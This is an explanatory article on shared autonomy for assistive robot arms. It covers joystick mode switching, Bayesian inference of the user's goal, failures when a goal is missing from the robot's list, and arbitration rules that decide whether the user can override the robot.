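# Shared autonomy for assistive robot arms: how user corrections work and where they fail

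## What is shared autonomy, and why use it for an assistive robot arm?

In shared autonomy, a person and software control a robot together. The person may supply part of every movement, or only some of the decisions, and the software supplies the rest. Surgeons, drivers, and people with severe motor impairments use such systems. For this last group, the robot is often an arm with a gripper, fixed to a wheelchair or a table, that can bring food to the mouth or fetch things from a shelf.

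In *Development of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control System for Assistive Robotic Manipulators*, Ding, Styler and colleagues (2022) divided having a drink of water into five steps: open a cabinet, take out a cup, fill it at the tap of a water jug, drink, and put the cup back on the table. A wheelchair user who controls the robot arm with a joystick and no help from software has to specify every movement of the gripper, and cannot command most of those movements at the same time.

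### Seven movements and one joystick

To close a gripper around a cup, the user must control the gripper's position in three directions, its tilt about three axes, and the opening and closing of its fingers. Each of these seven is a degree of freedom, an independent way the arm can move. An arm needs six joints to reach any position at any tilt, and some arms have a seventh joint that lets the elbow swing while the hand stays still. Users rarely drive the joints one at a time. The joystick usually moves the gripper in straight lines or turns it about an axis, and software calculates the joint angles, so even manual control involves some computation.

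A standard wheelchair joystick has two degrees of freedom, and some models add a third by letting the user twist the stick. This is too few to control the whole arm at once, so the user usually presses a button to change what the stick controls, which is called mode switching. Ding and colleagues' set-up with a two-axis stick had four modes. The first moved the gripper forward, back, left and right; the second moved it up and down and rolled the wrist; the third tilted and turned the wrist; and the fourth worked the fingers. With a three-axis stick, the set-up needed only three modes.

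To open the cabinet door, the user drives the gripper towards it in the first mode, switches to the second to reach the height of the handle, switches to the third to line up the wrist, returns to the first to move in, and switches to the fourth to close the fingers. Grasping the handle therefore takes four switches, assuming no mistakes. The door swings on an arc, so the gripper then has to move backwards and sideways while the wrist turns. Turning the wrist requires a different mode, so the user pulls a little, switches, turns a little and switches back. In Ding and colleagues' evaluation, a 36-year-old man with an incomplete spinal cord injury at the neck made 24.5 switches on average to open the door. The whole drink task took him 57 switches and about five and a half minutes, averaged over two attempts, even though the filling step was simulated without water.

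Users can also make mistakes when they lose track of the mode. In another attempt, with software assistance, a fault removed the mode display from the man's screen. He meant to move the cup away from his mouth but opened the gripper instead and dropped it.

Many people who could use such an arm cannot use a joystick. *Turning Assistive Machines into Assistive Robots* (Argall, 2015) describes the alternatives for people with high spinal cord injuries: a sip-and-puff straw, which turns sucking and blowing into commands, and an array of switches in a headrest. Most of these devices produce a one-dimensional signal of preset size, so a harder puff does not move the arm faster. With one-dimensional input, each of the arm's seven degrees of freedom needs its own mode. A head tracker can move a pointer in two dimensions, but people tend to use the pointer to pick commands on a screen. *Active Robot-Assisted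 Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) reports that a man with quadriplegia used a head tracker and a one-button mouse this way at home for more than 130 robot feedings in three days. Researchers have also read commands from the electrical activity of muscles and the brain. These signals are usually too coarse to complete a task without software to interpret them.

Argall calls it a paradox that the more severe a person's impairment, the harder it often is for them to operate the machine that might help.

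### What manual control costs

Two figures recur in the literature on these arms. Both come from small samples, and later papers sometimes quote them loosely.

Mode switching took 17.4% of task time in a 2016 study by Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa, *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*. After five minutes of training, six able-bodied novices used a three-axis joystick and a Kinova MICO arm to dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew the lid of a coffee jar. The researchers counted any pause in joystick movement just before or after a mode change as switching time. Each switch took roughly one to three seconds, depending on the modes involved. Participants made more than 100 switches each on average over about half an hour, and they did not get significantly faster at switching.

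For disabled users, the figure is more likely to be too low than too high. It includes only the pauses for switching, but switching also affects how people move the robot between pauses. In a second experiment by Herlant and colleagues, with a simulated robot on a flat map, some people took a longer route to avoid switches when each one took a second. The figure also leaves out tasks that people abandon. The team interviewed three daily users of Kinova's JACO arm, who said that simple tasks such as eating took so many movements that they often gave up and left the task to a caregiver.

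The second figure is 45 minutes to pick up one piece of fruit and bring it to the mouth. Styler, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, cite it as "up to 45 min", from an expert user of a Kinova arm. The original account, in Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, is slightly different. One of ten participants in a feeding study was an expert user of the Tecla, a device for operating electronics through switches, and had access to a Kinova arm without autonomous features. He was not timed, but he told the researchers that the task would take him approximately 45 minutes. The study's own trials, in which the robot did the moving, averaged a minute and a half.

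One man's estimate is weak evidence of the typical time, and measured times are much shorter. Two disabled men in *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (2021) each took more than five minutes to complete a dessert task when they steered the fork directly. The estimate does show how long a task can take for someone with a restricted input and a small, soft target.

Some of the delay comes from the slowness of the arm itself, which better sharing of control will not fix. *A Quantitative Analysis of Activities of Daily Living* (2021) reports that published assistive robots take 40 to 90 seconds for motions that a human arm completes in a few seconds. It estimates that with robot reaches, half an hour of cooking and eating would take two hours.

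Software can make mode switching easier while leaving the user in charge of all the motion. Herlant and colleagues had software change the mode at the moment that would minimise total time. Their 13 participants, again steering a simulated robot on a flat map, preferred this to switching by hand, though they finished no sooner. *In Time and Space* (2023) tested software that proposes and previews a useful combination of movements for the stick, and found shorter task times and a lower perceived workload than with ordinary switching. *Point and Go* (2025) rearranged the axes, which also reduced task time and the number of switches. According to *LAMS* (2025), most automatic methods need demonstrations or hand-written rules for each task. The user also still has to steer the gripper all the way to the cup.

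### From manual control to full automation

Shared autonomy gives some of that steering to the software. Argall's notation makes the options easy to compare. Let *q* be the user's command at a given moment, *u* the command from an automatic controller, and β the rule that combines them. The arm then executes

*û* = β(*u*, *q*).

Under manual control, *û* is *q*, and the user makes all 57 switches. Under shared control in the narrow sense, both commands shape the same movement. For instance, the user pushes the stick roughly towards the cup, and the software adjusts the path so that the gripper reaches it squarely. In a variant called divisible control, the user and the software control different degrees of freedom. For example, the user moves a full cup while the software keeps it level.

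In traded control, the user and the robot take turns, so *û* is *q* for a while and then *u*. Ding and colleagues' system works like this, although they call it shared control. The user drives the arm until its wrist camera finds a printed tag on the cabinet, then selects the tag on a touchscreen, and the arm grasps the handle and opens the door by itself. The arm picks up the cup in the same way. At the jug, it lines the cup up with the tap and returns control to the user, who decides how much water to pour by how long they press the cup against the tap.

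With supervisory control, the user's input sets the goal for *u* and no longer enters β. The user selects "water" on a screen, watches the arm carry out the five steps, and intervenes if something goes wrong. With full automation, the software would decide when to offer a drink, without even a selection from the user.

Papers do not label points on this range consistently. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' "low autonomy" mode, the user chose the piece of fruit, the angle of the fork and the moment of feeding, but never steered the arm. In their "full autonomy" mode, the user could still choose the fruit. In *Physically Assistive Robots*, a review of 87 papers, Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak (2023) instead ask who senses, who plans and who acts, since a system may automate one of these and leave the others to the user.

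### Space robots and the two names

*Shared Control/Autonomy*, a 2026 survey by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, gives the best account of where the terms came from. The first was "supervisory control", which Ferrell and Sheridan proposed for settings where direct control was not feasible, such as when signals were long delayed, and also for assistive uses. "Shared control" appeared in the early 1970s at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for systems that observed an operator's inputs, inferred the intended task and adjusted the robot's motion to fit. "Shared autonomy" followed about twenty years later, with projects such as ROTEX, a German robot experiment in which local sensor feedback handled details like turning a shaft. Operators on the ground had delayed signals and a poor view, and the robots of the time could not be trusted to work alone. A person using a sip-and-puff straw has a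 different bottleneck, but the engineering problem is similar because a capable person must still direct a capable arm through a limited connection.

Early papers used the two terms interchangeably. Later authors tried to distinguish them but disagreed on how. Some reserve "shared autonomy" for systems that adjust their own level of autonomy, while Styler and colleagues distinguish the terms by whether the user or the system initiates an autonomous function. Hagenow and colleagues treat them as synonyms, which seems sensible because they overlap in practice. Research in the field included arms for disabled people by the early 1990s, when the MANUS wheelchair arm was in development. Assistive robotics is now the largest application in the survey, with 49 of 195 papers published from 2020 to 2024. User studies across the whole field are small, with a median of ten participants.

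### Why not automate the whole task?

Letting the arm fetch the water alone would spare the user laborious manual control, but one objection is reliability. Ding and colleagues bench-tested each autonomous step of the drink 20 times, starting with the gripper in a fixed orientation. The success rates were 85% for opening the cabinet, 85% for taking the cup, 90% for filling, 95% for drinking and 100% for putting the cup back. If failures are independent, the arm has about a 62% chance of completing the whole sequence, even in a prepared scene with tags on the objects. Failures near the face are also more serious than a dropped cup. Nanavati and colleagues mention choking and cuts.

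When automation fails, the user faces the difficulties of manual control again. If the gripper is badly aimed, the user must find the right mode, fix the error and then return to what they were doing. Herlant and colleagues observe this problem in schemes that leave most of the modes to the robot.

The other objection to full autonomy would apply even if the arm were perfectly reliable. How much water to pour and when to take a sip are up to the user, and a camera can't detect those choices from the scene. Argall notes that users of assistive devices also tend to want to give up as little control as possible, even when giving up more would save effort. The case for shared autonomy rests on both objections, and better robots will weaken the first but not necessarily the second.

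### Steering, correcting, overriding and stopping

Any scheme between manual control and full autonomy needs a way for the user to change what the arm is doing, and the user may want four quite different things from these changes.

Ordinary steering is the input that the scheme requires in normal use, such as pushing the stick towards the cup. A correction changes how the robot does the task while the robot continues it. If the arm is raising the cup too high and the user nudges it down, the cup should still reach the mouth, but at a lower height. An override makes the robot abandon its own plan and follow the user's. For example, a user who notices that the cup is dirty might drive the arm back to the cabinet for another. A stop halts the motion without specifying what should happen next.

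Some systems do not offer all four. Ding and colleagues fixed the handovers between user and robot in advance, and they list the user's inability to override these handovers as a shortcoming. Users insist most clearly on being able to stop the robot. Nanavati and colleagues report that people want to be able to do this at any time, for example with an emergency button they can reach. In some systems, the user can then steer the arm by hand and decide when it resumes.

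A stop button has one meaning, but the other three kinds of input often arrive through the same device and can look identical. If the arm is carrying a full cup towards the user's mouth and the user pushes the stick to the left, the push may be the user's normal share of the steering, a correction because the cup is coming in a few centimetres off, or the start of an attempt to put it down on the table to the left. The arm should respond differently to each, and a one-dimensional switch gives it even less information to tell them apart.

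## How does the robot work out what the user wants?

To interpret an ambiguous push of the stick, the robot must estimate the user's goal from her inputs, which is called goal inference. The estimate is usually a belief, a set of probabilities over the things she might want, which the robot updates with every new input. Designers decide separately how far the robot should act on that belief.

### Bayes' rule over a list of goals

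The calculation starts with a list of candidate goals, such as the objects on a table. Each goal has a prior probability, which is the robot's estimate of how likely that goal is before the user touches the joystick. Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues (2015) gave every object the same prior in *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation*, in which two people with tetraplegia steered an arm through electrodes implanted in the brain. A robot with a record of its user's habits could give some goals higher priors than others.

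The robot also needs a model of the user. For each goal on the list, the model gives the probability that a person who wanted that goal would make the input the robot has just received. Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with the prior:

P(goal | input) = P(input | goal) × P(goal) / Σ [P(input | goal′) × P(goal′)]

The denominator sums over every goal on the list, so the probabilities add up to one. These probabilities become the prior for the next input. The system in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) repeats this update 50 times a second.

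The hard part is the user model. If it assumed that people always push straight at what they want, one crooked push would rule the cup out for good. If it assumed that people push at random, no push would carry any information. The usual compromise is the noisily rational model, in which better inputs are exponentially more likely. Each goal gets a cost, for instance the distance still to travel, and the probability of a movement is proportional to

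exp(−β × cost).

Here β is the rationality parameter, not the combining rule that Argall writes with the same letter. In the model, a high β makes the user almost certain to choose a movement close to the best one, while a β of zero makes all movements equally likely. Most systems fix β in advance, typically at 1, according to *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021).

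Suppose that a cup and a bottle stand on the table, and each has a starting probability of 0.5 of being the goal. Let the likelihood of a push be proportional to exp(2 cos θ), where 2 is the rationality parameter and θ is the angle between the push and the direction of the goal. A push straight at the goal has a cosine of 1. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a likelihood of the same form, but usually compares the push with the motion the robot would make for each goal, because some motions, such as opening an oven door, do not follow a straight line.

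The user pushes at about 26° to the cup and 60° to the bottle, which gives cosines of 0.9 and 0.5. The two likelihoods are proportional to exp(1.8) and exp(1.0), or 6.05 and 2.72. The priors are equal and cancel, so the belief in the cup is 6.05 / 8.77, or 0.69. A second push with the same cosines raises it to 0.83 and a third to 0.92. (In practice the angles would shift a little as the gripper moved.)

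A higher β makes the probabilities change faster. With β at 0.5, the same three pushes would raise the cup's probability to only 0.65, and at 5 they would raise it above 0.99. A suitable value depends on the person and the device. Someone with a tremor will produce many pushes that are weak evidence of her goal, and a high β would make the robot too confident in what it infers from them. Gopinath (2022), in *Active Intent Disambiguation, Control Interpretation, and Arbitration for Assistive Robotics*, models this error separately by distinguishing the action the user meant to perform on the device from the one the device measured.

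The layout of the goals matters at least as much. If two pieces of fruit lie side by side, a push might have cosines of 0.90 and 0.88 to them. At a β of 2, it would then take 55 such pushes to bring the belief to 0.9, compared with three for the cup. Javdani and colleagues saw this problem in a feeding study with several bites of food on one plate. A comparison system, which gave no help until its confidence in a single bite reached a threshold, took 29.4 seconds on average to get there and assisted for only 31% of the time. It measured confidence by the fork's distance to the most likely bite, so some of the delay comes from that measure.

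Mode switching makes the problem worse. In each mode, the joystick moves the gripper along only one or two axes, so every useful push may fit both goals equally well. To address this, Gopinath has the software choose a mode, or move the robot to a position, in which the user's next input will make it clearer which goal they want.

Some systems simplify the calculation by looking only at where the gripper started and where it is now. This works when the user alone moves the arm. Once the robot is helping, its own motion towards the cup looks like further evidence that the user wants the cup, and Javdani and colleagues warn that the robot's belief then reinforces itself. They avoid this by updating the belief only on the user's inputs. *TASC* (2025) instead helps only with the gripper's rotation, so the gripper's path through space still reflects only the user's inputs.

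### When the user changes her mind

After three pushes towards the cup, the user decides that she wants the bottle. She makes three pushes towards it, each with a cosine of 0.5 to the cup and 0.9 to the bottle. Each one cancels one of the earlier pushes, so the belief in the cup falls from 0.92 to 0.83, then 0.69, then 0.5. Three clear signals for the bottle have only returned the robot to its starting uncertainty. She needs three more before the belief in the bottle reaches 0.92. If she had made ten pushes towards the cup, she would need ten towards the bottle just to return to 0.5.

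The same thing happens if the robot guessed wrong and she tries to correct it. The new evidence has to outweigh the old before the robot changes its guess, and she cannot see how much old evidence there is. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) calls this lack of visibility a transparency problem.

Javdani and colleagues assume that the user's goal never changes, and the arithmetic is correct if that holds. But people change their goals, and they allow for this when they watch others. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* describes a Bayesian model of how observers infer another agent's intentions. The initial model did not match human judgements, but versions that allowed for subgoals and changes of goal matched them.

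A robot can make the same allowance by assuming a small chance at every step that the user has switched goals. If that chance is one in ten before each new push in the example, three pushes raise the cup's probability to 0.87 instead of 0.92, and two opposite pushes are then enough to lower it to 0.41. Gopinath describes a filter like this, in which the belief also drifts back towards a resting state when the user stops giving input.

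Fu and colleagues use a simpler method, capping the probability of any goal at 0.95. With that cap, four opposite pushes in the example make the bottle the more likely goal, however long the user had been steering towards the cup. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) includes an adjustable weight that trades the stability of the belief against its responsiveness. With all of these methods, a belief that forgets quickly will also shift further when the user's hand slips.

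### Gaze, speech and cameras

The robot can use other evidence in the same calculation. Jain and Argall (2019), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, combine several non-verbal cues in one Bayesian filter. Suppose a person who wants the bottle is twice as likely to glance at it as a person who wants the cup. If the glance and the push are independent given the goal, a glance at the bottle halves the odds that the user wants the cup. After the first push in the example, the glance would lower the belief in the cup from 0.69 to 0.53.

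Gaze is a promising signal for people who cannot use their hands, but people also look at things they don't want. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2020) therefore adds a second signal. The user looks at an object on a screen and imagines moving an arm. The system selects the object only when the probability of imagined movement, estimated from a headset that reads the brain's electrical activity, is above 0.6. The users in that experiment were healthy, so it doesn't show how well people with severe impairments could keep both signals steady. Posture is less promising still, because most methods that read intentions from body movement assume the user has intact physical abilities, according to *Intention Reasoning for User Action Sequences*.

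The user could say what she wants. Naming an object aloud is quick, but it is harder to describe where on the table to put a cup or how large a bite to cut, and Javdani and colleagues point out that such goals form a continuum. Jain and Argall add that having to announce each goal could increase the user's cognitive load, and many disabled users cannot rely on speech at all. Even when the robot is told the goal, it may not help well. Fu and colleagues compared their system with SAPS, a method that received each goal as a spoken instruction. Eight of the 12 participants ranked SAPS last, and some complained that it often resisted their inputs.

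Cameras address another weakness, which is that somebody has to write the list of goals. Muelling and colleagues' system matched camera images against a stored library of 3D object models, so it could find a canteen anywhere on the table, but only if the library included a model of it. Newer systems need less preparation. *GUIDER* (2026) assigns probabilities to feasible grasps without a predefined list of goals. TASC narrows the candidates by how objects relate to one another. Once the user is holding an object, TASC keeps only the candidates that the held object could plausibly act on.

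Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can suggest activities as well as objects. *CASPER* (2025) uses one to interpret short stretches of joystick control by applying common sense about the scene. But *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) notes that the top-ranked goal from such models often switches back and forth.

Fu and colleagues keep the Bayesian update and use a language model only to list possible goals. The model receives a description of the scene and makes many independent proposals, such as "open the oven". The software merges proposals that mean the same thing and stops requesting more when it estimates a 95% chance that the next would repeat an earlier one. It sets each goal's prior from the number of times the model proposed that goal. The model writes new lists as the task goes on, so "put food in the oven"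 can appear once the oven is open.

In the study, this system inferred goals more accurately than CASPER, and 11 of the 12 participants preferred it to the three alternatives. It was no faster than plain joystick control, but users spent less of the time steering. The participants came from a university campus. Printed markers identified the objects, so the study tested the system's goal inference more than its vision.

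### VOSA: replacing the list with a camera

*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents Vision-Only Shared Autonomy (VOSA), the most direct test of whether a camera can replace a prepared list. A depth camera on the wrist of a Kinova arm views the table. An off-the-shelf detector counts the objects, a clustering algorithm divides the camera's three-dimensional points into that many groups, and the centre of each group becomes a candidate goal. The method assumes that the detector counts the objects correctly, even if it mislabels them.

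VOSA does not use Bayes' rule. At each moment it gives every candidate *g* a score,

score(*g*) = 0.3 × agreement + 0.7 × exp(−distance),

where agreement measures how well the user's push matches a step towards the object, and distance is how far the gripper is from it. The robot assists towards the object with the highest score. Since the score has no memory of past pushes, a user who changes her mind has no old evidence to undo. She does have to overcome the weight on closeness, which can favour a nearby object over a distant one that she is pushing straight at.

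Eighteen people from a university campus used a game controller to do three tasks. They did each task without assistance, with VOSA, and with a second assistant that scored goals in the same way but got its list of objects from the researchers. The researchers also gave both assistants the locations where objects could be put down, so VOSA had to find only the objects to pick up.

When the researchers' list was complete, users moved two objects onto pedestals significantly faster with VOSA than with unassisted control, and with much less joystick input. VOSA came within 10.5% of the informed assistant on time, a difference of about eight seconds, and within 16.3% on input. The abstract's claim that VOSA matched the informed assistant is fair for time but overstated for input, where the paper reports only weak support. Users' ratings did not differ significantly between the conditions.

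In the shelving task, a helper kept adding bottled drinks to the table while the user put them away, so the researchers' list went out of date. Both assistants required less time and effort than unassisted control. VOSA used slightly less time and input than the other assistant, but the differences were not significant, so this task did not support the prediction that VOSA would do better. VOSA received higher ratings for recognising the task and for helpfulness.

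In the remaining task, the target was behind two other objects, and Belsare and colleagues left it off the informed assistant's list. That assistant kept pulling the gripper towards one or other of the objects in front. It was significantly slower than VOSA, took more effort, and did worse than no assistance. Users rated their frustration with it at 5.3 on a seven-point scale, against 2.1 for VOSA and 1.6 for unassisted control. One user thought the task was impossible and said the robot was "stuck in an infinite loop". Users could finish only because the researchers had capped the robot's share of the movement at 0.8, which left users enough control to force the arm through.

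These results support using a camera to list graspable objects on a fairly clear table. They are weaker evidence for doing so in a crowded kitchen or for users with impairments. Three of the 18 participants preferred unassisted control in every task, even the one where the informed assistant had a perfect list.

### When the goal is not on the list

The informed assistant failed because it could only choose among the goals it had. Bayesian inference has the same weakness. Its probabilities must add up to one across the goals it includes, so it can assign a high probability to one of them even when the user wants something else.

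The user in the cup and bottle example might instead want a spoon that the robot has not listed. If her pushes towards the spoon have a cosine of 0.4 to the cup and 0 to the bottle, she is pushing 66° away from the cup, which is poor evidence that she wants it. But the ratio of the likelihoods is still exp(0.8), the same as when she was aiming near the cup, so the belief in the cup again climbs to 0.69, 0.83 and 0.92. This happens because Bayes' rule compares each goal only with the others on the list. Their probabilities must sum to one, so any probability the bottle loses goes to the cup, and none can go to a goal that is not listed.

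Zurek and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated arm that knew of two possible goals. When they steered it along the best path to a third goal it didn't know about, its belief in one of the known goals quickly went to 1. A system that set its level of help by that belief would have taken all control from the user and moved the arm to the wrong place.

People handle this case differently. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* cites an experiment in which observers saw a motion heading directly for a place they might not have considered, and supposed there was a new goal there. Methods that learn the link between inputs and goals from data still have this difficulty. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) notes that they struggle with intentions outside their training data.

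Zurek and colleagues' remedy is to stop fixing the rationality parameter. Their software estimates a separate β for each goal from how wasteful the user's movement would be if that were her goal:

estimated β = (time steps × input dimensions) / (2 × wasted cost)

The wasted cost for a goal is the cost of the movement so far, plus the minimum cost of reaching the goal from the current position, minus the minimum cost of the whole trip. An efficient path to the cup has little wasted cost, so the cup gets a high β. If the user is moving toward the spoon, which is not on the list, the wasted cost is high for every listed goal and every β stays low. The robot treats this as a sign that the list is incomplete and returns control to the user.

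Eleven people tried the method on a simulated arm, using a keyboard. When the goal or skill was missing from the list, they pressed fewer keys and strayed less from the intended path than with a standard assistant, which always helped towards its best guess. They did about as well as with no assistance, which is the best this step can achieve because it returns full control to the user. A user who finds joystick control exhausting therefore has to steer the arm without help until she has taught the robot the new task.

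The method can also mistake a known goal for a new one when the user's inputs are extremely noisy, as Zurek and colleagues acknowledge. This is a serious limitation for assistive arms because the people with the noisiest inputs could lose help they need. The opposite error is also possible. If the spoon is directly behind the cup, an efficient path to the spoon is also an efficient path to the cup until the gripper has nearly reached the cup.

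In Fu and colleagues' simpler test, the robot gives no assistance if the user's push has a negative cosine to the action for every listed goal. The language model then uses this mismatch when it proposes the next list. The test detects a user who is pushing away from all the listed goals, but it would miss one who is reaching for the spoon, because that push has a positive cosine of 0.4 to the action for the cup.

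A longer list omits fewer goals but brings back the problem of telling similar goals apart. Who or what writes the list also matters. Fu and colleagues' software normally drops a goal that the language model has proposed only once, which keeps the list manageable and removes many absurd suggestions. This may also remove something unusual that a particular user wants to do in her own kitchen. Even a complete list would leave out how she wants the robot to reach her goals, for example by keeping a full cup low over the table.

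## Who prevails when the user and the robot pull in different directions?

Once the robot has estimated the user's goal, its software can plan a movement, which will not always match the user's command. Arbitration is the rule that turns the two into the one movement the arm makes. Most rules produce much the same motion when both point towards the cup, but they differ when the user pushes left and the software's plan goes right.

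The rules differ in whether a user can override them by holding the stick hard over in one direction. Under some rules the arm goes that way at once, under others only after a delay, and under a few it may never do so. The outcome also depends on how hard the user is able to push.

### Averaging the two commands

The simplest common rule is a weighted average. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, wrote it as

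u = (1 − α) × u_user + α × u_robot

where α is the blending weight, the robot's share of the movement. They showed that many older methods are special cases. Software that pushes an arm away from obstacles, for instance, averages the user's command with a repulsive one at a constant α. A system that takes over completely near an object has an α that jumps from 0 to 1. Blending is still popular: Hagenow and colleagues count it in 32 of the 195 papers in their survey, second only to optimisation methods with 41.

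Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that α should rise with the robot's confidence in its prediction. One of their measures of confidence is max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is a distance beyond which confidence is zero. They called assistance "timid" if α stays small even when confidence is high, and "aggressive" if α becomes large when confidence is still low.

A conflict along a single line shows what α means for the user. She pushes towards the bottle at full speed, +1, while the software commands full speed towards the cup, −1. The arm moves at

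(1 − α) × 1 + α × (−1) = 1 − 2α.

With α at 0.7, the result is −0.4, so the arm moves towards the cup at 40% of full speed even though she is pushing the stick as far as it goes the other way. At 0.5 the arm stands still, and below 0.5 it moves in her direction. A designer can therefore ensure that her full push determines the arm's direction by capping α below 0.5. With a cap of 0.4, her full push moves the arm her way at only 20% of full speed.

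The cap does not protect someone who can push the stick only halfway. Her command is 0.5, so the arm moves at 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.1, towards the cup. A user whose strongest push is *m* prevails only if α is below *m*/(1 + *m*), which is a third for a half-strength push and a fifth for a quarter-strength one. A cap that works for able-bodied participants in a laboratory can fail for the people the arm is meant for. The designer could rescale the stick so that her strongest push counts as 1, but this would also magnify her slips.

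Mode switching creates a second gap in the protection. The average applies separately to each direction of movement, and the user's command is zero in any direction the current mode does not cover. If the robot turns the wrist the wrong way while the user is in a mode that moves the gripper, the wrist turns at 0.4 even with the cap, because she cannot oppose the rotation in that mode. She can switch modes to stop it, but then she can no longer oppose how the robot moves the gripper.

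Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the arm cannot enter a state in which it stays frozen whatever the user does, except in contrived cases, such as when the robot's command always exactly opposes hers and α is tuned to cancel it. The theorem does not guarantee that she can override the robot. In the example with α at 0.7, the arm moves, which is consistent with the theorem, but it moves the wrong way.

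### When pushing back changes the blend

So far α has stayed fixed during the conflict. In practice the user's resistance can change the robot's confidence, and with it α. In Dragan and Srinivasa's study, when the robot headed aggressively for the wrong object, users quickly moved against it, its confidence dropped, and it followed them again. They concluded that users can easily correct such an error.

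That conclusion depends partly on the interface. A camera tracked the eight participants, all students, as they steered the robot with their own bodies, so the input was a complete arm pose. The software predicted that the participant wanted whichever object was closer to that pose. She could correct a wrong prediction by reaching towards the object she wanted, even if the robot's hand lagged behind. A joystick user can only push from the gripper's current position. If confidence depends on the gripper's distance from the predicted goal and α has passed 0.5, even a full push cannot stop the gripper from approaching the wrong object, and α rises further as it approaches.

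The user does better if confidence comes from her inputs. In the earlier cup-and-bottle example, let α equal the gap between the two beliefs. Three pushes towards the cup bring α to 0.83. If she then pushes towards the bottle, α falls to 0.66 after one push, 0.38 after two and zero after three, so she regains the larger share on the second push. After ten pushes towards the cup, she would need nine towards the bottle to regain it. She can therefore override the robot, but only after a delay that depends on her earlier inputs.

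Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, used a confidence measure that responds directly to disagreement. Like VOSA's score, it is a weighted sum of closeness to the goal and agreement between the two commands. Agreement is the dot product of the commands, which for full commands is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposed. With equal weights, a full push straight against the robot brings the confidence to zero or below even when the gripper is touching the object, so α drops to zero and the user has full control. This takes only a moment, because the software averages commands over 0.6 seconds. With VOSA's weights, which favour closeness, the confidence could still be as high as 0.4 during the same push. This drop in confidence may be how Belsare and colleagues' participants forced the arm past the wrong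 objects, even though by the head-on calculation they would lose at the cap of 0.8.

Muelling and colleagues built in two safeguards for their brain-implant users. They guaranteed the user a minimum share of control, which they adapted to each person's needs and abilities. They also added a break-away rule, which raised the user's share when her command and the software's differed greatly, so that she could break away. This rule comes closest to a real override within blending, since it does not wait for the robot to revise its estimate of her goal. But it relies on a usable signal, and Muelling and colleagues describe commands decoded from the brain as especially noisy and erratic. A burst of noise could look like a large disagreement.

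A low α also has a drawback. In Dragan and Srinivasa's study, aggressive assistance was faster for every participant on hard tasks when the robot had the right goal. When it had the wrong goal, timid assistance was significantly better. They estimated that aggressive assistance would save time overall only if the robot was wrong in fewer than 16% of cases, but this figure is rough because the sample was so small. Some participants did not notice that the aggressive mode had taken control, because the robot was doing what they intended.

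In a longer paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that arbitration should depend partly on the user. Gopinath and colleagues let users do the tuning. Their rule had three parameters: the confidence at which assistance starts, the confidence at which it stops increasing, and the maximum α. Seventeen people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, tried the arm and then asked for "more", "less" or "a little more" help. An operator translated each request into changes to the parameters, initially in steps of 0.1, and halved the step when someone reversed a request. Everyone settled on a setting, though some chose less assistance than would have given the best performance because they wanted to keep more control. However, the settings changed only between tasks, so a participant who was losing a conflict with the robot could not turn the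 assistance down until the task ended.

### Planning for every goal at once

Systems that blend usually commit to the most likely goal before they help. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) describes a method that instead plans for all the goals together. This was the first version of the method whose goal inference appeared in the last section. It treats the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions in which part of the situation is hidden, in this case the user's goal.

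For each goal *g*, the software estimates the cost of taking action *a* now and then finishing the task as well as possible. It weights these estimates by the belief *b*(*g*) and adds them:

Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) × Q_g(x, a, u)

Here *x* is the arm's position and *u* is the user's input. The software moves the arm in the direction that lowers this total fastest. Computing an exact solution is too hard because it would also have to consider how each action might change what the robot learns later. Hindsight optimisation avoids this by assuming that the goal will become known at the next step.

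If the cup and the bottle are both ahead of the gripper, moving forward makes progress toward both, so the robot can help before it knows which one the user wants. If the gripper is midway between them, no movement helps with both, and the assistance grows with the belief gap much as it does in blending. The approximation also protects the user somewhat. It assumes that the goal will become known, so the robot gains nothing by resisting her to see how she reacts. Javdani and colleagues expected such probing to frustrate people.

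The cost function, C(s, a, u), protects the user's control more directly. Here *s* combines the arm's position with the goal, *a* is the robot's action, and *u* is the user's command. Costs in such models do not normally depend on an observation such as *u*, but Javdani and colleagues allowed it because earlier work suggested that users like to keep control. A designer can therefore penalise any action that departs from the user's command.

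A simple case shows how far a penalty of this kind protects her. Let *w* be the weight on the squared difference between the arm's movement and her command, *v* the value of moving towards a goal, and *m* the gap between the robot's beliefs in two goals that lie in opposite directions. The robot picks the *a* that minimises

w(a − u)² − v × m × a,

which gives a = u + vm/(2w). The arm carries out her whole command, plus a push towards the likelier goal. If that extra push is 0.5, her full opposing command wins at a speed of 0.5, while a half-strength command only brings the arm to a standstill. If the extra push is 1.5, she loses even at full strength. The outcome depends on the weight that the designer puts on the penalty.

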